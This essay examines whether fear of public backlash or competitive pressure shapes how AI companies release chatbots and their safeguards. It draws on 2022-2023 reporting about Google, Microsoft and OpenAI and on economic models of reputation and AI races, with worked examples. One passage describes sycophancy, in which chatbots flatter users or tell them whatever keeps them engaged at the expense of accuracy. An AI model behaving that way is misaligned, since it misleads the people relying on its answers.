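# Public Backlash, Competition and the Safeguards on AI Chatbots

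## The two claims and where they came from

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. Google, Microsoft, Meta and many smaller firms have their own. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. A chatbot can write a decent letter or explain a tax form. It can also state falsehoods as fact (known as hallucination), insult the person using it, or give advice that would be fatal to follow. Its makers often know about such flaws before they release it.

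People disagree about what keeps a company from releasing a flawed chatbot. One answer is backlash, meaning public disapproval that threatens to hurt the company through lost users, bad press, lawsuits or new laws. According to the backlash claim, fear of this harm leads companies to hold back flawed chatbots and to pay for safeguards, such as testing before release, warnings, and refusals to answer unsafe requests.

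The competition claim is that companies have too much to lose to rivals by holding back. A company that spends another six months on testing may lose its users to a rival in the meantime, so it releases early even if it is afraid to. Under the same claim, competition would also push companies to hide the flaws in the chatbots they release, because a company that tells customers what its chatbot does badly looks worse than rivals that keep quiet about the same limitations.

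The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a company can fear a backlash if it releases a chatbot and also fear falling behind rivals if it waits. They differ on which pressure is usually stronger, and for which flaws.

### The winter of 2022 to 2023

Before ChatGPT, the big tech companies were cautious about AI, and some of their staff resented it. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a January 2023 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, drew on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. Some people at Google complained that their best technology never became a product because the company feared bad publicity, such as over a biased model. Before launching or publishing their work, Meta staff had to answer questions about how outsiders might misread it.

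AI companies had precedents to worry about. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down in less than a day, after trolls had prompted it to call for a race war. In November 2022 Meta pulled Galactica, a tool that summarised scientific research, after three days. Google had a chatbot named LaMDA, but from August 2022 it let the public try only a limited version. Meta released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, that same month, and the response was tepid. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring because Meta had made it safe. For example, it would change the subject if a user brought up religion. ChatGPT would discuss religion, and it had more than a million users within five days.

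About a week after ChatGPT came out, Google employees asked their bosses at a staff meeting whether the company was losing its edge to less careful startups. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which drew on CNBC's reporting, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean answered that a bad chatbot could damage people's trust in Google's other products. Dean cited "reputational risk" and, in Entrepreneur's account, said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". This is the backlash claim, made by people who were deciding Google's approach at the time. It also suggests that fear of backlash affects established companies more than new entrants, which have no trusted search engine to damage.

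Pichai and Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, have both since repeated the point. Pichai said in October 2025, in remarks that NDTV reported, that the chatbot hadn't reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". But he also listed other mistakes, chiefly that Google hadn't taken the technology seriously enough or bought enough computing power for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's story adds that Google had commercial reasons to hold back, because a single chatbot answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links and could expose Google to more liability. Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google had fired from its ethics team, thought Google was slow because it had no business reason strong enough to risk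 its reputation. If she is right, the fear was real but would hold Google back only until it stood to make more money from a chatbot.

It lasted a few weeks at most. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. It reported that senior leaders had declared a competitive "code red" by December 2022. The New York Times reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. That December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. She said products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but on fairness "80, 85 percent" might be enough.

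When Google asked staff to test its new chatbot, Bard, one employee found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February 2023, another wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March, Gennai overruled an evaluation in which members of her team had said Bard wasn't ready. Google then opened it to the public. Gennai disputes part of this account, saying she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

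In between, a February demonstration of Google's Bard included an error about the James Webb Space Telescope. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For better or worse, this story was not written by a computer*, the error cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, some $100 billion. Google released Bard the following month anyway. It is hard to say whether investors were reacting to the error itself or to the sign that Google had fallen behind. If they were reacting to Google falling behind, the loss gave the company a reason to hurry.

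On February 7, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Semafor reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "The race starts today." Fortune (2023) quoted an interview with The Verge in which he said he wanted people to know that "we made them [Google] dance".

Microsoft's hurry had started earlier. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* described a recording in which a vice president, John Montgomery, told the company's ethics and society team that the pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". Microsoft had just cut that team to about seven people, from roughly 30 in 2020, and it eliminated the rest in March 2023. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in such work was growing. The meeting took place about five months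 before the final cut, so around October 2022, before ChatGPT was out. The shock of ChatGPT therefore can't explain Microsoft's haste. Microsoft may have been hurrying to take search customers from Google, which was competing to keep them. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the competition claim in March 2023 in an NPR story on the website of GBH, the Boston public broadcaster. He said a company that tries to anticipate every type of interaction may take so long that "you're going to be undercut by the competition". But in the same interview he said Microsoft had not released its Bing chatbot responsibly, and that it was "very unclear" where to draw the line between testing and speed.

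OpenAI expressed the same worry in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which accompanied its new model that month. The report listed racing dynamics and a resulting decline in safety standards among OpenAI's particular concerns, and gave them as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launch. Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that delaying the launch another six months would help slow the race, but OpenAI launched without the extra delay.

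One critic, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, called the pattern "a race to the bottom". The phrase means that each company lowers its safeguards because its rivals do or might, until all of them have less safety than they would like. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its testing to release sooner, the others feel pressure to match it, and safety becomes a competitive disadvantage.

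Two things from the same months don't fit that picture neatly. First, competition can also punish a badly behaved product. Fortune (2023) argued that Microsoft would risk its early lead if it didn't fix Bing's behaviour in long conversations and a rival then showed that its own chatbot could manage them. Second, Google openly acknowledged that its chatbot hallucinated. Pichai told the television interviewer Scott Pelley in April 2023 that hallucinations were "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved the problem (quoted in Murray, 2023). Admittedly, this candour carried little commercial risk, because a flaw that every model has gives customers no reason to prefer a rival. Disclosure can also help a company release a flawed product sooner, and it may have helped Google's launch. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive shortcomings as long as the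 company called its new products "experiments".

### Exit and voice

"Backlash" covers everything from a cancelled subscription to a lawsuit. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the usual way of dividing it up in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain to try to get things changed, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving straight away and gives them a reason to speak up. Exit hurts a firm directly, but managers can't tell from falling sales what went wrong. They can learn that from complaints, though they can ignore them if the customers have nowhere else to go.

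Hirschman doubted that more competition means more discipline, even though it lets customers leave more easily. One of his starting points was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railway no longer faced the people who would have complained most. He also noticed that when all the firms in a market share a defect, disappointed customers may move from one firm to another, with each firm gaining about as many as it loses. Hallucination, by Pichai's own description, is a shared defect of this kind.

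Chatbot users both leave and protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the campaign against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model to which some users had become attached. It draws on earlier research that found people are more likely to protest when leaving is difficult and they have few ways to complain. Users who thought their companion existed only inside ChatGPT couldn't take it to another company, so they protested. According to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), users of a companion chatbot in China combined the two responses, organising boycotts and waves of bad reviews and taking their complaints to consumer-protection agencies and courts.

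A few of the AI companion users interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) had reported harmful experiences to the platforms and met deflection, blame or silence. Some of the less attached users said they might switch platforms instead, especially if they could take their conversation history with them.

The protesters in the GPT-4o and Chinese cases demanded the return of a product they loved rather than more safeguards. These cases are exceptions to the usual assumption behind the backlash claim, which is that an angry public wants safer chatbots.

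### What companies hold back, and which flaws

The claim that backlash restrained a company can mean three different things. The company may have withheld a release, as Google did with the full version of LaMDA. It may have reversed one, as Microsoft did with Tay. Or it may have changed how it prepared its next product. Mollman (2023) credited the Tay disaster with part of Microsoft's later lead over Google in AI, which would be an example of a company learning from its embarrassment.

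One claim can be true without the other. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) covered two cases from June 2024. Microsoft delayed the broad release of Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable record of what has been on a user's screen, over privacy and security concerns. Google had already put AI summaries at the top of its search results, and it reportedly showed fewer of them after the backlash. Axios noted that the flaws in both products were known. In Google's case, the prospect of backlash did not stop the release, but the backlash itself partly reversed it. That helped later users somewhat, but not anyone who had already followed a bad summary.

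It also matters who can see the flaw. Some flaws are obvious to users. When the Bing chatbot insulted an Associated Press reporter and compared him to Hitler, he needed no expertise to tell that something was wrong, and Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations. Users can punish a company for a flaw like this, and a better-behaved rival can profit from it, so backlash and competition may well both push the company to fix it.

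Users don't notice some other flaws. A Google tester judged that Bard's advice on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death", but a beginner asking the same question couldn't know that. Flattery is even harder to notice because people enjoy it. It is part of what is called sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with users or praises them at the expense of accuracy or their own good. One of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called competition "a major factor" in why chatbots tell users whatever keeps them engaged. That is one person's opinion, but the reasoning is easy to follow. A company doesn't lose customers over a flaw they can't see, and it may lose some by pointing the flaw out.

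Third-party harm falls on people who aren't using the product. The trolls who got Tay to post antisemitic slogans were satisfied users, while the people Tay abused had never asked it anything. Tay's posts were public, so the backlash came within hours. Most chatbot conversations are private, and an outsider harmed by one may never learn of it. Outsiders also can't protest by leaving a product they don't use, so they can only complain, go to the press or turn to the courts.

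Companies sometimes foresee a public backlash. In a memo reported by Platformer, Microsoft's ethics team warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles and that the artists' complaints would bring "negative PR". The team suggested blocking artists' names as prompts and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

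### What different kinds of evidence can show

The events of that winter fit the competition claim well, but nobody can rerun them without ChatGPT to see whether Google would have kept waiting. All case histories have this problem, because they give only the order of events and sometimes the stated reasons, which often come from people with an interest in defending what they did.

Economists' models make the logic explicit, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about what customers see and what companies want. Experiments can isolate a cause. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. This resembles Google's behaviour in December 2022, but the participants were playing a game,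 with no search business to protect and no risk of press coverage.

Auditors can measure what a chatbot discloses about itself or what a company publishes, but not the reasons for either. Usage data can show whether people left after a scandal, but rarely whether they left because of it. A company's written rules record its promises, and the test is whether the company follows them when they make a release inconvenient.

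## When the threat of losing customers restrains a seller

Customers can't leave a seller over a flaw they don't know about, so economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson's "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970) separates "search qualities", which buyers can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from "experience qualities", which they learn only by using the product, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna.

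Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying them. In the usual example, car repair, the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) write in their survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, that the customer's worry doesn't disappear after the car is repaired and the bill is paid.

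### What users can tell about a chatbot's answer

Chatbot answers can fall into either group. Whether a short program runs is an experience quality, because the person who asked for it sees an error message within seconds if it doesn't. But a program that runs can still contain a security hole, which its user may discover only after a break-in, or never.

A subtly wrong medical answer is closer to a credence good. Suppose a chatbot recommends a useless cream for a rash. The user credits the chatbot if the rash clears up by itself, and may well blame the rash rather than the advice if it gets worse.

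Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 patients' questions from the telemedicine site HealthTap. Four physicians checked the answers and put 44% in a low-accuracy group. When 98 members of the public tried to tell the model's answers from doctors' answers, they were right about half the time and about as confident when wrong as when right. In a second experiment, people rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The model is long out of date, so the 44% can't be used to estimate today's error rate. Readers' difficulty spotting errors is less likely to have changed, since it came from their lack of medical training.

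People did somewhat better in *But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026) in which 115 people judged 15 chatbot answers about common health problems. Five of the answers were inaccurate. Depending on the answer, between 42% and 77% rejected the inaccurate advice and between 11% and 36% accepted it. The researchers had an AI tool write the wrong answers on purpose, which may have made the errors easier to spot, and no clinician checked which answers were accurate. Participants also rejected some of the good advice. For example, 30% disagreed with an accurate answer about a child's high fever. If users leave over good answers as well as bad ones, a company has less to gain from being careful.

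Training doesn't ensure that people can judge a chatbot's answers reliably either. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to questions about medicines. A beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's 70 answers, an advanced evaluator in 33% and an expert in 56%. They agreed too little for the ratings to count as reliable.

Users can catch some errors by checking an answer elsewhere before acting on it, but then they are doing the company's quality control. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts this checking as a cost to users, along with the cost of correcting decisions they based on false answers.

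Competition alone doesn't solve the problem. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a market in which self-interested experts compete for one-time clients and aren't liable for bad work. Standard theory predicts that they will provide the cheap treatment and charge the price of the expensive one. If they are liable, it predicts that the total income of everyone in the market doubles, from 12 units to 24. But many chatbot users come back every day, so the company has repeat business to lose.

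### Why future profit keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when repeat business is enough to make a firm deliver the quality it promised. They assumed that managers care only about money, and that customers can't see quality before they pay and can't go to court if it is poor. They also assumed that if a firm gives one customer worse quality than promised, every customer hears about it and stops buying from that firm.

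Even with customers this well informed, firms cheat in an ordinary competitive market. Competition pushes the price of a good product down to the cost of making it, so an honest firm expects no extra profit from keeping its customers and loses nothing when they leave. A firm that sells a bad product as a good one keeps the difference between the good product's price and the bad one's cost. Customers who understand this refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, so firms supply only that.

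A price above cost gives a firm a reason to stay honest, because cheating would lose it customers and the future profits they bring. The firm stays honest if those profits are worth more today than the one-off gain from cheating. At 5% interest, for example, a profit of $1 a year forever is worth $20 now, so the firm won't cheat for less than $20. Klein and Leffler called the extra that customers pay "protection money".

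How much the threat of losing customers restrains a seller depends on the gap between its price and the costs it could recover by shutting down. Money that it has spent and can't get back, such as on advertising or a specialised machine, works like a deposit that it forfeits when customers leave. A firm that earns only a normal return can therefore still have a lot to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a company will struggle to recover if nobody wants to use the model.

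In this theory, customers punish a seller when quality is worse than they expected, not whenever it is bad. If a company calls its chatbot an experiment, as Google did, users expect less of it and have less reason to feel cheated.

### A worked example

Klein and Leffler assume that customers always find out when a seller delivers lower quality than it promised, and always leave. Chatbot users often do neither, so the condition below extends the argument to customers who may not find out or may not leave. It is an illustration, not a published result.

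Each customer pays a price p per period. Careful production costs c_H per customer, and careless production costs a lower amount, c_L. The interest rate is r. The chance per period that customers notice careless production is d, and s is the share of them who then leave for good.

1. By being careless for one period, the company saves c_H − c_L on each customer.
2. By being careful, it earns p − c_H on each customer in every period. That income, starting next period and continuing forever, is worth (p − c_H) / r today.
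3. The company loses this income only if customers notice and leave. Its expected loss per customer is therefore d · s · (p − c_H) / r.
4. Care pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving. Multiplying both sides by r gives:

d · s · (p − c_H) ≥ r · (c_H − c_L)

The same condition applies to a company that plans to be careless in every period. If d and s are both 1, it reduces to Klein and Leffler's condition for a firm that can't sell more when it cheats.

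If p = 20, c_H = 15, c_L = 10, r = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the company earns 5 per customer by being careful and would save 5 by being careless. Care pays if d · 0.2 · 5 is at least 0.1 · 5, so the chance that customers notice, d, must be at least 0.5.

Suppose a rival then forces the price down to 16. The profit from careful production falls from 5 to 1, but carelessness still saves 5. If s stays at 0.2, d would have to be 2.5 to keep the company careful, which is impossible for a probability, so the company will be careless even if customers are certain to notice. But the rival also gives customers an alternative. If s rises to 0.8, a d of about 0.63 is enough.

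| Price | Share who leave after noticing | Profit per customer from care | Chance of noticing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 1 | none is enough |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1 | about 0.63 |
| 17 | 0.8 | 2 | about 0.31 |

Competition makes it easier for customers to leave, but it also reduces the profit a seller loses when they do. At a price of 16, the second effect is larger, so customers have to be more watchful than before the rival arrived. At 17, the first effect is larger. More competition therefore strengthens the restraint on a seller only if the share of customers ready to leave grows by a larger factor than the profit on each of them shrinks.

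Several features of the chatbot business shift this balance. The threat of losing customers is weakest with free users who see no advertisements. The company loses money on every answer it gives them, and if they leave, it loses only the chance that they would have paid later. But Klein and Leffler noted that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller price premium to stay honest, since it has more future business to protect. They also thought the threat worked better for products that people buy often, and many people pay for chatbots monthly.

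Their theory also fits Google's worry in December 2022 that a bad chatbot would damage trust in its other products. One bad product puts all of a firm's sales at risk if customers respond by buying less of everything it sells.

Urgency weakens the threat of losing customers. If r is 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the first example, care pays only if customers are certain to notice. A startup that will run out of money next year may care even less about later profits. In Klein and Leffler's extreme case, everyone knows when a firm will close. It will cheat in its last period, so customers won't trust it in that period, which gives it a reason to cheat in the one before, and so on back to the start. If nobody is sure of the date, the threat can still work.

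The threat is also weak when a seller who cheats can expand sales greatly at little extra cost. Klein and Leffler's example was issuing money, which costs almost nothing to produce. Chatbots cost more to run, because every answer uses computing power, but a chatbot company can add users much faster than a carmaker can increase production.

### Established companies and newcomers

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) asked whether a newcomer to a market could ever catch up with an established company that had far more data but had to be more careful.

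Each company in the model trains a linear regression, a simple statistical predictor that stands in for a chatbot. The most useful answer to a question can differ from the safest one. Each company chooses what share of its training examples to label with the useful answer and labels the rest with the safe one. A larger share of useful labels improves performance but increases safety violations. If violations exceed a certain limit, the company suffers reputational damage, which the model assumes it must always avoid. The incumbent's limit is stricter than the entrant's. Users simply choose the company whose product performs better.

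The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of training examples with which the entrant can match the incumbent's performance while staying within its own safety limit. This number is finite even when the incumbent has unlimited data. Suppose the safety limit forces the incumbent to label a fifth of its examples with the safe answer. More data helps it learn that mixture of labels more exactly, but the mixture differs from the most useful answer, so some error remains however much data it has. An entrant with no safety limit can label every example with the most useful answer. Its error keeps shrinking as it adds data and eventually falls below the incumbent's remaining error.

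L measures how far apart the useful and safe answers are, and τ, which is smaller than L, is the incumbent's limit. With unlimited data, the incumbent's shortfall is (√L − √τ)². The entrant's error with N examples shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν), where ν measures how fast data improves performance. Setting the two equal gives a threshold number of examples proportional to (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν).

For language models, the paper uses an estimate of 0.34 for ν, which makes the threshold very sensitive to the limit. In a hypothetical case where L is 1, a limit of 0.64 lets the incumbent use useful labels for 80% of its examples and leaves it with a shortfall of 0.04. If the limit loosens to 0.81, the share of useful labels rises to 90%, the shortfall falls to 0.01, and the entrant needs nearly 60 times as much data to enter the market.

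An entrant with its own safety limit can still enter the market if that limit is looser than the incumbent's. As the two limits get closer, the entrant's advantage in achievable performance shrinks. Each halving of that advantage multiplies the data the entrant needs by about eight at first, and by about 15 in later halvings. If the limits were identical, no finite amount of data would be enough to compete with an incumbent that had unlimited data.

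In this model, fear of backlash makes the incumbent safer but sends some of its customers to a less careful company. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom for safety, but they also think closer scrutiny of dominant companies could make the market more competitive. Customers' departures work against safety here because users judge only performance. Unlike Klein and Leffler's customers, who leave over bad quality, these users leave because safeguards have made the product less useful. Users who found Meta's BlenderBot boring may have done the same.

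The result depends on newcomers escaping scrutiny, an assumption that Jagadeesan and colleagues support with reasons rather than data. As one reason, they cite a 2023 White House order and a California bill that put stricter requirements on models trained with a lot of computing power. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some other rules still use thresholds for training computing power, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these may work less well now that developers can improve a model by using more computing power when it answers instead of when they train it. A capable newcomer could therefore stay below the threshold.

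The other reason is that a company with more users has more people who might catch it doing something wrong. This is plausible, and Klein and Leffler made a similar point about large firms, whose customers are more likely to have friends who buy from the same firm. But a newcomer may not stay small for long. OpenAI grew quickly after it released ChatGPT, so any protection it got from obscurity can't have lasted.

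It is also unclear whether newcomers have less to lose than established companies. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a paper on how companies could overbill customers for using language models, says smaller providers have "less reputation to lose", but a startup with one product may not survive a scandal that Google could absorb. The paper also notes that carmakers falsified emissions data and that the tobacco industry manipulated research for decades. Both were established industries with reputations to protect, but buyers couldn't easily check their claims. The assumption that newcomers have less to lose is probably safest in their first months and for flaws that only a large number of users would uncover, and is weaker for flaws that one user can capture in a screenshot.

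### Harm that the seller doesn't pay for

The discussion so far has assumed that the people harmed by a bad product are its customers. Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI fall on others, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. They give the example of people depicted in fake intimate images that someone else made. As with Tay, the users responsible are satisfied and the victims were never customers. In the worked condition, s is then zero, so taking care isn't profitable, no matter how certain discovery is or how high the profit. Economists call this a market failure, because the company doesn't bear the full cost to society. Exit can help only if other customers leave in protest.

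Delay weakens the threat more gradually. If customers notice a careless period only T periods later, the company divides the expected loss by (1 + r)^T. In the first example, a delay of seven periods raises the required d from 0.5 to about 0.97. With a delay of eight, no value of d is enough. By the time customers notice, the company may also have replaced the model, and many users may have left for other reasons.

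A careless company loses less business when the harm it causes is hard to trace. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers know which firm made a product. If they don't, one firm's poor quality reduces sales across the whole industry. For example, someone who reads a false article by an unnamed chatbot may trust all chatbots a little less, and the company responsible bears only part of that loss.

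According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), companies are likely to do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others.

Lawsuits could make companies pay for some of the harm that the threat of losing customers doesn't prevent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little sign that the major AI developers would be unable to pay damages, but more difficulty in proving who caused a harm, especially when several AI systems produce it together. Bengio and colleagues write that responsibility may also be divided among the developer of a model, the businesses that build on it and the people who use it. They are unsure whether existing liability law is adequate.

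Neither lawsuits nor the threat of losing customers would help with the worst outcomes. An expert quoted anonymously in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argued that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, but wouldn't be held liable if it caused human extinction. Customers couldn't respond by leaving either, since none would survive.

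### When exit restrains a release

High profits can make up for a low chance of discovery, and the reverse. But if nobody would notice a flaw, or nobody would leave over it, no profit margin is high enough. Exit is likely to hold back a release when:

- Users can recognise the flaw, or hear about it from someone who can, soon enough for the company to care.
- They know which company is responsible.
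- The flaw is worse than they expected when they signed up.
- They prefer the safer product, even if its safeguards make it less useful or less pleasant.
- Enough of them would leave, which usually requires a rival without the same flaw.
- The company would lose a lot if they left, whether in subscriptions, in sales of its other products or in investments that it can't recover.
- It expects to stay in business and can afford to wait for future profits.
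- Carelessness wouldn't save it much money or win it many new customers before the flaw came to light.
- The people harmed are its customers, or its customers would leave on their behalf.
- Its managers foresee all this before the release. Otherwise exit can only make them repair or withdraw the product afterwards.

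## How competition affects safety and disclosure in economic models

Customers can punish a company by leaving only if they have a rival to go to, but that rival also gives the company a reason to hurry. Economists and AI researchers have modelled both effects, and their conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what a company gives up by being careful and who pays when its product goes wrong.

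### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

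Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum ability a team can have, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, the teams' abilities usually differ so much that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to 0, the winner depends on who takes the fewest precautions, so every team drops them.

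Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s · e to the team, because its own AI and a rival's are equally likely to work and it values its own success more by e.
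3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.
4. The gain and the cost balance when s · e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e · n). If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk.

Teams behave differently if they know more. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, based on Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

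| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in every column, and more hostility between teams raises the risk almost everywhere. The effect of information is less obvious. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it cuts safety if the runner-up is close. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, e, so at full hostility (e = 1) a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

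Adding teams can, however, make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Teams can also be safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own when skill and hostility both matter little.

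Teams in the model cut corners on safety even though they take into account that a disaster would leave the winner with nothing. Google's behaviour in December 2022 also fits the prediction about information, since Google had just learned from ChatGPT how capable a rival was.

The chatbot market is unlike this race in other ways. It has no finish line, and several companies can sell similar products at once. The model also has no customers who could leave or complain, so it can't show whether backlash would slow the teams down.

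Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, write that models of AI races typically find companies sacrificing safety to compete, under a wide range of assumptions. But the models they cite all assume a trade-off between safety and performance, which largely explains that result. Bova and colleagues add that competition can leave companies and governments with poorer tests for dangerous abilities, or stop them from acting on the test results.

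If more teams make the race more dangerous, having fewer companies might help. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a Brookings working paper, Vipra and Korinek (2023) accept that a few large producers may take better account of safety risks because they are under less pressure to hurry. They also warn that customers have less power over such producers, and want regulators to set standards for quality and disclosure instead.

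### What could stop companies from racing

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, described racing as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers, which show what one company earns.

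| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival is careful. The company earns 4p on average if it is careful and 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, if it is careless. It earns more by being careless whatever p is, so both companies are careless and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 4 each by being careful.

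Askell and colleagues list five changes that make cooperation more likely. In this example, companies could trust each other more, which raises p. They could earn more than 4 by being careful together, or less than 2 by being careless together. The only careful company could lose less, and the only careless company could earn less than 5.

They also asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, industry self-regulation, liability and market forces make companies in older industries pay for more of the harm their products do. Together these raise "the bottom" to a level that regulators and customers can accept.

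Suppose that fines and lawsuits cost any careless company 1.5 on average. Carelessness then earns 0.5 + 3p, so care is better if p is above one half. The companies still need some trust in each other, but they no longer need to be selfless. Backlash can have the same effect if it hits every careless company. If it spares newcomers, an established company has good reason to expect them to cut corners.

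Self-regulation has worked better in some industries than others. The US nuclear power industry set up an organisation that inspects its plants, and this scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and punish companies that fall short.

They expected all these forces to be weaker for AI, partly because customers can't judge how safe a system is and the company may misjudge it too. But they weren't certain that companies would race. A company that enters a market late can learn from the first one's research and mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the advantage of being first. AI companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier than in a single race. And companies that agree to be careful can still compete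 over everything else.

### When competition leads to more spending on safety

In the models discussed so far, a careful company falls behind its competitors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that safety costs money but doesn't make a product worse, and finds that competition can make companies spend more on safety.

The model has one provider, which makes a language model, and several downstream firms, which build products on it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Events happen in this order:

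1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over a fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

In the main version, only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still has a reason to care about them, because agencies will pay a higher fee for a model that causes them less trouble.

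An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Suppose it spends $8,000 on safety and gains $10,000 in profit before that expense, $7,000 of it taken from rivals. The agency is $2,000 better off, but the industry is $5,000 worse off, since it has spent $8,000 to gain $3,000. Because each agency counts the profit it takes from others, they all spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

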